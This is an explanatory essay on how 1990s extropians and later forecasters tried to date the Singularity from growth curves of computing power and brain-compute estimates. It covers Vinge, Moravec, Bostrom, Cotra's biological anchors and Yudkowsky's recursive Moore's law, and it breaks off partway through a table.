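# Extropian forecasts of the Singularity and the case against dating it from curves

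## Who were the extropians, and what did they mean by the Singularity?

The extropians were a circle of transhumanists who gathered in the 1990s around the magazine *Extropy*, a small organisation called the Extropy Institute, and an email list. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Many extropians also expected a Singularity within a few decades, meaning a break in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. Some predicted its date from curves of computing power, population or historical milestones. Others were among the first to argue that such curves cannot fix a date. The two sides often misunderstood each other, partly because they used "Singularity" to mean several different things.

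### The circle

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) traces the extropians' name to *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow created in 1988. Max More defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, roughly the opposite of "entropy" in its loose sense. The movement had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which arises without a planner, as in a market. Most extropians were libertarians.

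The extropians looked forward to molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. They expected it to supply tiny computers, desktop factories and robots small enough to repair a living cell, and so to end ageing and disease. Some hoped for uploading, or running a person's mind as a computer model of the brain. Many had arranged for a company to freeze them at death, in case a later technology could repair the damage.

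The press found the extropians entertaining. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". It reported their special handshake, their new surnames (More had changed his from O'Connor), their proposal to privatise the oceans and the air, and their plan for a party at the far edge of the universe. Their institute was run from an office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, California. It had about 360 paid-up members, another 500 people followed its email list, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. But McClellan also wrote that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same ideas, and he thought the extropians' extremism revealed something about American technological culture.

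The list had many notable members for its size. Robin Hanson, an economist, was already proposing markets in which people would bet on ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about machines that improve their own design, and wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, came to transhumanism when it was, in the words of The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a "fractious quasi-utopian movement". Anders Sandberg later studied models of rapid growth at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hal Finney and Nick Szabo are now better known for early work on digital money. The wider circle included Drexler; Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book *The Spike* (1997) was about the Singularity; and Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about economies of cooperating software agents.

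### Where the word came from

The word "Singularity" and the argument behind it have separate origins. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Neither man tied this idea to intelligent machines.

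The argument about machines comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

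Good's argument depends heavily on his definition. If a machine surpasses every human at everything, it surpasses human engineers at engineering, and it is hard to deny that it could improve on their designs. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly it would do so. Each improvement might take a week or a decade, and the next one might be harder than the last. The argument gives a reason to expect feedback once such a machine exists, but Good's guess about the century was a separate judgement.

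Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "Singularity" with the argument about superhuman intelligence. He had spoken about the idea since the 1980s and set out his thoughts in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The essay named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind when he used the word. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030.

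The extropians' own FAQ, by Krieger and colleagues, defines the Singularity differently. It describes a loop in which new technology supports a larger population, and more brains then find the next technology sooner. Krieger and colleagues expect fundamental limits such as the speed of light to slow this growth eventually, so progress must be fastest at some particular time. They call that time the Singularity, "singular" because it happens only once. They give Vinge's meaning as an alternative, the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future. That horizon would recede as people approach it.

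### The debate of September 1998

Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic for long. To get one version of the idea examined properly, in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's. Thirteen did: Gregory Benford, David Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Vinge answered them one by one, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list. Eight of the comments reappeared in a book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

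Several invitees did not comment, including Good, Drexler, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. The debate is therefore a good record of the views of interested people in and around the circle, but not of expert opinion in 1998. Still, the commenters did not all agree with Vinge. He remarked in his reply that critics in earlier years had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind. This time they mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Max More went further and expected a fast but continuous "Surge" instead of a Singularity.

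In his comment, Bostrom distinguished three claims that the word could involve. "Verticality" means that progress becomes so fast that its graph is nearly vertical. "Superintelligence" means that an intellect far more capable than any human appears. "Unpredictability" means that people cannot know beforehand what follows. Vinge seemed to hold all three, and Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. Suppose that a superintelligence appears and progress becomes nearly vertical, but people had foreseen the result fairly well. Would that count as the Singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

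He also doubted Unpredictability itself. The builders of a superintelligence might choose its values, and anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it would make. If people could know nothing about the outcome, they would have no reason to steer towards a good one, since they could not tell which of their actions would help.

Vinge replied that his position came down to two claims. He thought superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that its existence would make further progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He considered a vertical curve of progress only a plausible side effect. He had borrowed "singularity", by way of general relativity, as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, and did not mean that anything becomes infinite. When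 McCluskey proposed "transcendence" as a less misleading name, Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity".

### What a date would be a date of

In his contribution, Broderick also reported Sandberg's division of the Singularity into three ideas. In the Transcension, people become something more than human, and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading. The Inflexion Point is the place on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which present observers cannot usefully predict events. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas, because so many discussions of it ended by saying that nobody can predict anything beyond it.

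A forecast of "2035" means something different under each definition of the Singularity. If the Singularity is the creation of a superintelligence, 2035 is the date of an event, and people alive that year could check it, given an agreed test. If it is near-vertical progress, the forecaster must first specify a rate of progress, because world output might begin doubling every year decades before it doubles every week. A Transcension by uploading could come to one person in 2035 and to another in 2060. An Inflexion Point in 2035 would be the year of fastest change, which observers could confirm only after change had slowed. The date of the Prediction Horizon depends on who is looking and when, so "2035" is a claim about how far ahead a forecaster in the 1990s could see.

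Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "Singularity" in use, among them a disaster of growing complexity and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he thought few if any people found plausible. He sorted most uses into three groups (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence) and credited the grouping to Bostrom's 1998 analysis. Yudkowsky grouped the meanings in nearly the same way in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and added that the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends the present trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes that those machines will not speed the trend up, contrary to the intelligence explosion, and that he can predict what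 happens after they arrive, contrary to the prediction horizon. This objection does not apply to a forecaster who uses the trend only to date the arrival of the first such machine, as the extropians mostly did.

Hanson wanted the 1998 discussion to be about timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world if their descendants had a billion years to work on it. He thought Vinge's view was radical because it put the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson asked for an analysis that would support this, and did not get one that satisfied him. On 16 September, in one of the posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he gave up. He now thought that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that superhuman minds would bring big changes, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon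 and how fast were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to defend them. This is a little unfair to Vinge, who had offered an analogy. People solve problems faster than natural selection does because they can simulate the world in their heads, he argued, and machines will run such simulations faster still. But though he wrote that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, he gave no figure for the machines, only "much higher speeds", which is too vague to give a rate of progress or a date.

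### Three ways to grow

Stating a rate of progress requires a growth formula, and nearly all the arguments about dates use one or more of the same three. In these formulas, X is the quantity that grows, whether computing power, population or knowledge, and t is the time in years.

In exponential growth, the doubling time d is constant: X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/d), where X₀ is the starting value. With a doubling time of two years, X is 32 times its starting value after ten years, 1,024 times after twenty, and about a quadrillion times after a century. However long the growth lasts, X is finite in every year.

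In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. The simplest formula is X(t) = C/(T − t), where C and T are constants. If both are 50 and t is measured in years, X starts at 1 and takes 25 years to reach 2, another 12.5 to reach 4 and another 6.25 to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 50 years. At t = 50 the formula divides by zero, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

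A logistic curve begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Sandberg writes its rate of growth as r(K − X)X, where X is the growing quantity and r is a constant. As X nears K, K − X shrinks towards zero and growth stops. He expects a curve of this kind firstly because the universe may contain a limited number of useful facts to discover. Secondly, the 
volume available to a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light grows only as the cube of the elapsed time, and any exponential eventually exceeds that.

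All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 2 per cent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.6 | no value | 9.04 |

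Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Sandberg discusses the general rule that X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If the exponent φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X never becomes infinite. Any exponent above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, and an exponent of 2 gives the hyperbola in the table. From the same starting level and the same initial growth rate of 2 per cent a year, X becomes infinite in year 50 if the exponent is 2 and in year 500 if it is 1.1.

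Only the hyperbolic formula supplies a date of its own, the moment at which it breaks down. The logistic curve has a midpoint, near year 99 in this example, but the formula still works there, and X is growing by about 0.06 a year, less than three times its annual gain at the start. The exponential has no special moment, so to get a date from it, a forecaster has to take a threshold from elsewhere, such as the computing power of a human brain, and explain why crossing it should bring on the Singularity.

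## How did they get a date from the growth of computing power?

The usual threshold was the computing power of a human brain. A forecaster estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, found the figure for a computer of the day, and counted the doublings between the two. If B is the brain's speed, M is the machine's speed in the starting year t₀, and d is the doubling time in years, the machine catches up with the brain in the year

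T = t₀ + d · log₂(B/M).

Because the formula uses a logarithm, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date only a little. Someone who underestimates the brain by a factor of ten is off by only 3.3 doublings, or about seven years if computers double in speed every two years. An error in d matters more, because d multiplies the whole count of doublings. The formula also gives a date only for the hardware, so the forecaster has to assume that intelligence will arrive at the same time or a known number of years later.

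### The dates

The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the 1993 NASA version of Vinge's essay, begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," which meant by 2023. In the body of the essay, Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. He added a fixed window of 2005 to 2030 so that his own forecast could not keep moving later.

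Vinge based his forecast on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware, but he published no calculation. He described a workshop held in August 1992 by the computer maker Thinking Machines, where the participants disagreed widely about the brain's raw power. Most accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match it in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is nearly the same, though he did not say that he took it from that estimate. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, computers would match the brain in 2012 by the first minority's figure and in 2058 by the second's. Vinge thought that if the second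 minority was right, there might never be a Singularity, because hardware would stop improving once it became too hard for people to design without intelligent machines.

In his comment for the 1998 debate, Broderick placed the Singularity "around 2050, or maybe as early as 2020". He was reporting the opinions of a number of scientists and gave no calculation either. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, he calls extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith".

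Two papers from 1998 did include the calculations behind their dates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would have the power of a human brain in the 2020s. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom told the Extropians list about it that March in his post *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998). Bostrom's own paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. He based his hardware dates on the world's fastest supercomputer instead of a cheap machine, so they were earlier than Moravec's: 2004 to 2008 if the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 2015 to 2024 if it performs 10¹⁷.

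### The calculation in the extropians' FAQ

According to Krieger and colleagues, the "most common guess" in the circle for the arrival of the Singularity's near edge was about 2035. They called the trend in computers the strongest argument for this timing.

A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), and each synapse can carry at most 1,000 signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 300 MHz chip that handles 64 bits at a time processes 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer in 1998 could buy about 100 complete PCs, which together process about 2 × 10¹² bits a second. The brain's capacity is therefore about 50,000 times greater. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every two years since ENIAC, the electronic computer of the 1940s. At that rate, it would grow 65,536-fold in 32 years,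 enough to close the gap. The total brainpower of people and computers together should then begin "a rapid jump upward".

Counted from 1998, this gives 2030, and nothing in the calculation explains the five-year gap from 2035. Most likely, people in the circle already tended to guess 2035, and the calculation came close enough to support it.

The surviving copy of the FAQ also mixes material from different years. Its keeper, who signs some additions "rpm", last updated it in 2011. The calculation is dated 1998 and uses a chip of that time, but a passage just below it says that clock speeds levelled off at about 5 GHz, which nobody could have reported in 1998. The answer has no author's initials, so we cannot be sure who wrote which part.

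The table shows what happens to the date when one or two of the inputs change.

| Inputs | Gap | Doublings | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the FAQ, without rounding up to 16 doublings | 50,000 | 15.6 | 2029 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 50,000 | 15.6 | 2021 |
| Brain at 10¹⁴ | 50 | 5.6 | 2009 |
| Brain at 10¹⁴, doubling every 18 months | 50 | 5.6 | 2006 |
| One PC instead of 100 | 5 million | 22.3 | 2042 |
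| Brain at 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10 million | 23.3 | 2044 |

All of these changes are plausible. Bostrom used the 18-month doubling time, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴, and 2 × 10¹⁹ comes from a brain-simulation project that Bostrom later cited. The date also depends on whether the calculation uses the peak or average firing rate of neurons. Neurons seldom fire at 1,000 signals a second, and if they average 100, as Bostrom assumed, the FAQ's date moves from 2029 to 2022.

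### How much does a brain compute?

Bostrom's upper estimate matches the FAQ's 10¹⁷ partly by luck, which weakens it as independent support. He assumed five times as many synapses per neuron as the FAQ did, a tenth of the firing rate, and five bits per signal. These assumptions give 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down in the text, though his dates of 2015 and 2024 fit the unrounded figure. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

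Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, instead of counting signals. He chose it because its job is well understood and robot-vision programs do something similar. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain should take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

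Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. A general-purpose computer would need to run 3 × 10¹² instructions a second to examine moves as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak confirmation, because nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

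In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, part of the exchange that opens with Hanson (1998), Sandberg objected to using the retina as a model for the brain. The retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. But if the brain is equivalent to fewer retinas than Moravec supposed, it needs less computing power, so this correction should lower his figure. Sandberg's other estimate, based on the connections between columns of cells in the cortex, does support a higher figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second.

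Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because one large neuron with thousands of connections may do the work of dozens of small ones. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls how his estimates changed. In 1974 he compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and got 10¹² operations a second, which he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide in about ten years. In the mid-1980s he used the retina and a count of neurons and got 10¹³, which he expected to find in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he changed from neurons to volume and got 10¹⁴. Computing costs were by then falling faster than before, so he could expect the larger number in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, and his date hardly changed.

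The highest estimate came later, from Blue Brain, a project that set out in 2005 to simulate a small piece of cortex in biological detail. In a postscript that year, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. This figure is 21 doublings above Moravec's 10¹³, or 31 to 42 years of progress.

More neuroscience alone would not settle the matter, because the figures are for different things. Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do what the brain does, while Blue Brain's designers wanted to reproduce the cells. As Bostrom noted, a scientist can use any number of operations to simulate one neuron, and most of that detail may be irrelevant to intelligence.

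### What happened to the hardware

These were fairly good forecasts about computers. Bostrom expected a supercomputer to pass 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005. Supercomputers also passed his higher threshold of 10¹⁷ in time. In a note to his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky equates 10¹⁹ operations a second with ten "pods" of Google's TPU v4 chips. A single pod was therefore about ten times as fast as the FAQ's estimate for the brain.

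Forecasts about cheap machines are harder to judge. Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions a second in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method but thought a brain needed 2 × 10¹⁶, and expected $1,000 to buy that much in 2023. According to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own later data put the 2023 figure at about 10¹⁴. If so, Moravec was right and Kurzweil's forecast was too high by a factor of about 200. The essay expects $1,000 to buy only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2045. Kurzweil had expected 10¹⁷ by the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and this was the first step in his argument for a Singularity in 2045.

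The FAQ's own test was how much computing power an employer could buy for the cost of an engineer. Moravec put a researcher's cost at $100,000 a year, which would have bought about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023, at 10¹⁴ operations a second per $1,000. If one operation counts as one bit, that is a tenth of a brain's processing power, and the FAQ's threshold was still three or four doublings away. But the FAQ counted 64 bits per step for the 1998 chip, and on that basis the 2023 hardware processed more than 6 × 10¹⁷ bits a second and had already passed the threshold. The choice of unit alone makes a difference of six doublings, or twelve years at the FAQ's rate.

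The trend also held up only after some redefinition. Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and Bostrom complained in 1998 that it was no longer clear what the law stated. Its doubling time had gone from one year to two and back to about one, and people applied it to density and speed as if they were the same thing. He proposed restating it as growth in computing power per dollar. Clock speeds later leveled off, and manufacturers turned to using many processors at once. A forecast based on clock speed would have been badly wrong, while the FAQ's measure, performance for a given price, still worked.

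Bostrom thought even the restated law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or roughly 2012. Both of his dates for the higher brain estimate, 2015 and 2024, fall after that.

### Was brain-scale hardware enough?

The other premise was that machine intelligence would improve as hardware did. Moravec had evidence for this from his own field. A computer running a million instructions a second could track a white line, one a hundred times as fast could follow a road, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved in a similar way. He argued that AI had progressed slowly for thirty years because researchers had been using machines with about the power of an insect's nervous system throughout.

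Hanson thought Moravec had chosen convenient examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they believed that a lack of computing power limited progress in those fields. They worked instead on problems they thought were difficult because a program needed to know so much, and there was no particular reason to expect that work to advance as fast as computing power. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would endorse giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, since this ought to speed up AI if computing power determined its rate of progress.

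Moravec answered with a small model. He supposed that 1,000 researchers, whose computers doubled in power each year, would reach human-level AI in year 20. If half of them were fired and the savings spent on hardware, it could come in year 19. If all but ten were fired, the machines would be ready in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since progress also depended on trial, error and luck. This concedes much of Hanson's point. Hanson replied that the model needed a rate of discovery for a given number of researchers and machines. Without one, if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough. Neither had such a rate, so they could not turn a date for the hardware into a date for AI.

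The others mostly filled the gap with a guess. Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware "substantially more powerful" than the brain, but he did not estimate how much more powerful. Bostrom proposed copying the brain's methods of learning. He argued that these were probably few and simple because the cortex is so adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, for example, that region learned to respond to sights. He estimated that neuroscientists would learn enough to do this in about fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess".

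In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that computers had exceeded Moravec's estimate, the first hardware threshold, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, and that he had only meant to outline "the case for" an early date. None of this refutes his original argument, because he had warned that AI researchers might get access to such machines as much as ten years after the first one was built. Moravec, too, had said all along that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person.

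By 2020 AI researchers did have such machines. GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10²³ operations to train. A human brain would perform that many in 32 years by Moravec's estimate, or in 12 days by the FAQ's. GPT-3 was no match for a 32-year-old in most kinds of work, so either the higher estimates are nearer the truth or a given amount of computing does not always produce the same amount of intelligence. The comparison also shows that the calculations of the 1990s covered the computing needed to run a finished mind but left out the computing needed to produce one.

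### Yudkowsky against the method

Yudkowsky's essay of 2021 is an attack on this whole way of forecasting. He wrote it as a dialogue in which he argues with a series of forecasters, beginning in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec, who expects human-level AI in about 2010 because supercomputers will by then perform 10¹³ operations a second. (The real Moravec's dates of 2020 or 2030 were for a $10,000 machine.)

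Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build a mind at each level of knowledge. The first has a neat graph, but the second is hard to measure and almost nobody knows anything about the third. As knowledge grows, building a mind takes less computing power, while the amount available keeps rising, so at some point there will be enough. That is a reason to expect AI eventually, but nobody can tell when from the growth of computing power without also knowing how fast the requirement is falling.

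He did not think the brain's computing power could serve as the threshold for a machine mind, because machines use computation so differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that time. He was confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses, though an unskilled one might need far more.

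Yudkowsky uses electricity to show what is wrong with comparing the operations of brains and computers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy differently. He thinks the comparison of operations seems more reasonable only because people know less about it.

This goes a little too far, because computation has more to do with thinking than electricity does, and Moravec's examples from robot vision were real evidence that more of it helped. But they could not show that anything special happens at 10¹⁴. One of Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents falls back on a weaker claim, that ten million operations a second is surely too few for human-level AI and ten quintillion is probably enough. Yudkowsky replies that so wide a range might contain the answer by coincidence.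 The range covers about 40 doublings of computing power, which would take 60 to 80 years.

He had made the same kind of mistake himself. In 1999 he wrote that the "most realistic estimate" for when an AI would improve itself beyond human control was 2020. He mentions this reluctantly, because he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else can do better.

### Biological anchors

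The most elaborate version of the method is a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, an estimate missing from the calculations of the 1990s. Since nobody knew the figure, she used several "biological anchors" and gave each a weight. One started from the size of the human brain and the number of examples a neural network of that size would need. Another counted all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed over the course of evolution. She then projected the price of computing, the money companies would spend on it, and the rate at which better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The blogger Scott Alexander reports her results in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by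 2052, and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought this was Moravec's mistake with more steps. He noted that the middle of Cotra's range was about thirty years away, as in Platt's joke. He also thought her estimate was bound to be too late, because researchers would look for a different method that needed less computing rather than spend decades making one known method more efficient. He thought that treating better algorithms as a steady reduction in the computing needed led to the absurd conclusion that programmers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, with only 8 to 16 times its computing power.

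Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report as an attempt to pinpoint the date, when its main use was to set bounds. Its bounds did not depend on AI coming from the methods of 2020. If an expensive, unimaginative method would probably work by the 2050s, then AI will probably exist by then, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This is a sound defence of the late end of the range, provided that the unimaginative method would work. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to expect AI in 2030 or 2050, and Yudkowsky's objection stands for that purpose.

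Later revisions have all brought the date forward. By 2022 Cotra had moved to about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI's help with AI research, changed the middle date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both models with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent. Together, these errors meant that "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives about 2030.

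A difference this large in yearly growth soon outweighs the other factors. Over five years, growing by a factor of 3.6 a year gives a 600-fold increase, while a factor of 10.7 gives a 140,000-fold increase. Alexander puts the total growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, the slower rate reaches that by 2041 and the faster one by 2031, so this correction accounts for most of the change.

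Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Alexander explains that the paper measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements. On harder tasks, measured progress can be ten times as fast.

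He thinks the episode reflects fairly well on forecasting. Progress since 2020 has come largely from computing power, and as of 2026 he sees none of the upheavals in method that he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. He also credits Yudkowsky with being right that 2050 was too late. But he admits that the choice of anchors may have succeeded by luck, and his praise for the revised date of 2030 as matching "the current vibes" only compares one forecast with other people's forecasts. The correction came from measuring 2020 to 2025 in hindsight, and it changed the quantity that Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to graph.

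The extropians' formula included neither that quantity nor spending. Krieger and colleagues held the budget fixed at the cost of one engineer and assumed chips would get cheaper by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A 50,000-fold gap takes 31 years to close at that rate, but less than five at a factor of 10.7 a year.

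## Would machines that design faster machines reach infinite speed on a fixed date?

The forecasts described so far assumed that people would keep designing the computers. Yudkowsky thought the steady pace of improvement would end once computers matched human researchers, because computers would then do the research that makes computers faster.

### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky made the argument in four lines in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), a post to the Extropians list on 16 November. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. On a machine that is twice as fast, they do two years of work in one calendar year. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ +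 … = 4 years. Yudkowsky named this "recursive Moore's law". Two days later, he announced *Staring into the Singularity*, the essay that made the idea known, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996).

The result is the hyperbola X = 4/(4 − t), where X is the speed of computers relative to their speed when they matched human researchers, and t is the number of years since then. No real machine could follow this curve to infinite speed at t = 4. After thirty doublings, computers would be a billion times as fast as at the start, and they would have about six hundredths of a second to design the next generation, build it and move onto it.

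The recursion accounts only for the four years between human equivalence and infinite speed. The starting year comes from an ordinary hardware forecast, and it differs between editions of the essay. In the edition that Hanson quoted in September 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035 and infinite speed in 2039. Another edition gives 2021 and 2025. Papworth quotes the passage with these earlier dates in a blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*. The passage is probably from 2001, because it opens with the same question as Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. A modest change in the inputs could account for most of the difference. Counting from 1998, a doubling time of 18 months instead of two years would bring 2035 forward to about 2026.

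In August 2001 a reader named Charles Hixson applied the series to the computers of the day. Starting from March 2001 with a doubling time of 18 months, he found that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, replied that the scenario was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that even the metaphor could begin only when AI researchers as able as human ones were running on existing chips. The uneventful passing of 2025 does not refute the recursion, because that condition was still unmet in 2021. No machine could take over a chip designer's job then, so the four years had not started.

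### Does each doubling get harder?

Hanson had written that the pace of self-improvement depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If it gets harder fast enough, smarter beings will take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did, and Hanson thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky replied in his 1996 post that recursive Moore's law would outpace any task, no matter how its difficulty scaled. The next day, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would double every two subjective years.

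The second objection identifies the assumption that produces the date. If every doubling takes two subjective years, the hundredth doubling needs no more research than the first. Suppose instead that each doubling needs f times as much research as the one before. The machines work twice as fast after each doubling, so the time it takes changes by a factor of f/2. If the first doubling takes two years, the nth takes 2(f/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years. When f is below 2, these times shrink and add up to

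2/(1 − f/2) = 4/(2 − f) years.

| f | f/2 | First four doublings, in years | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
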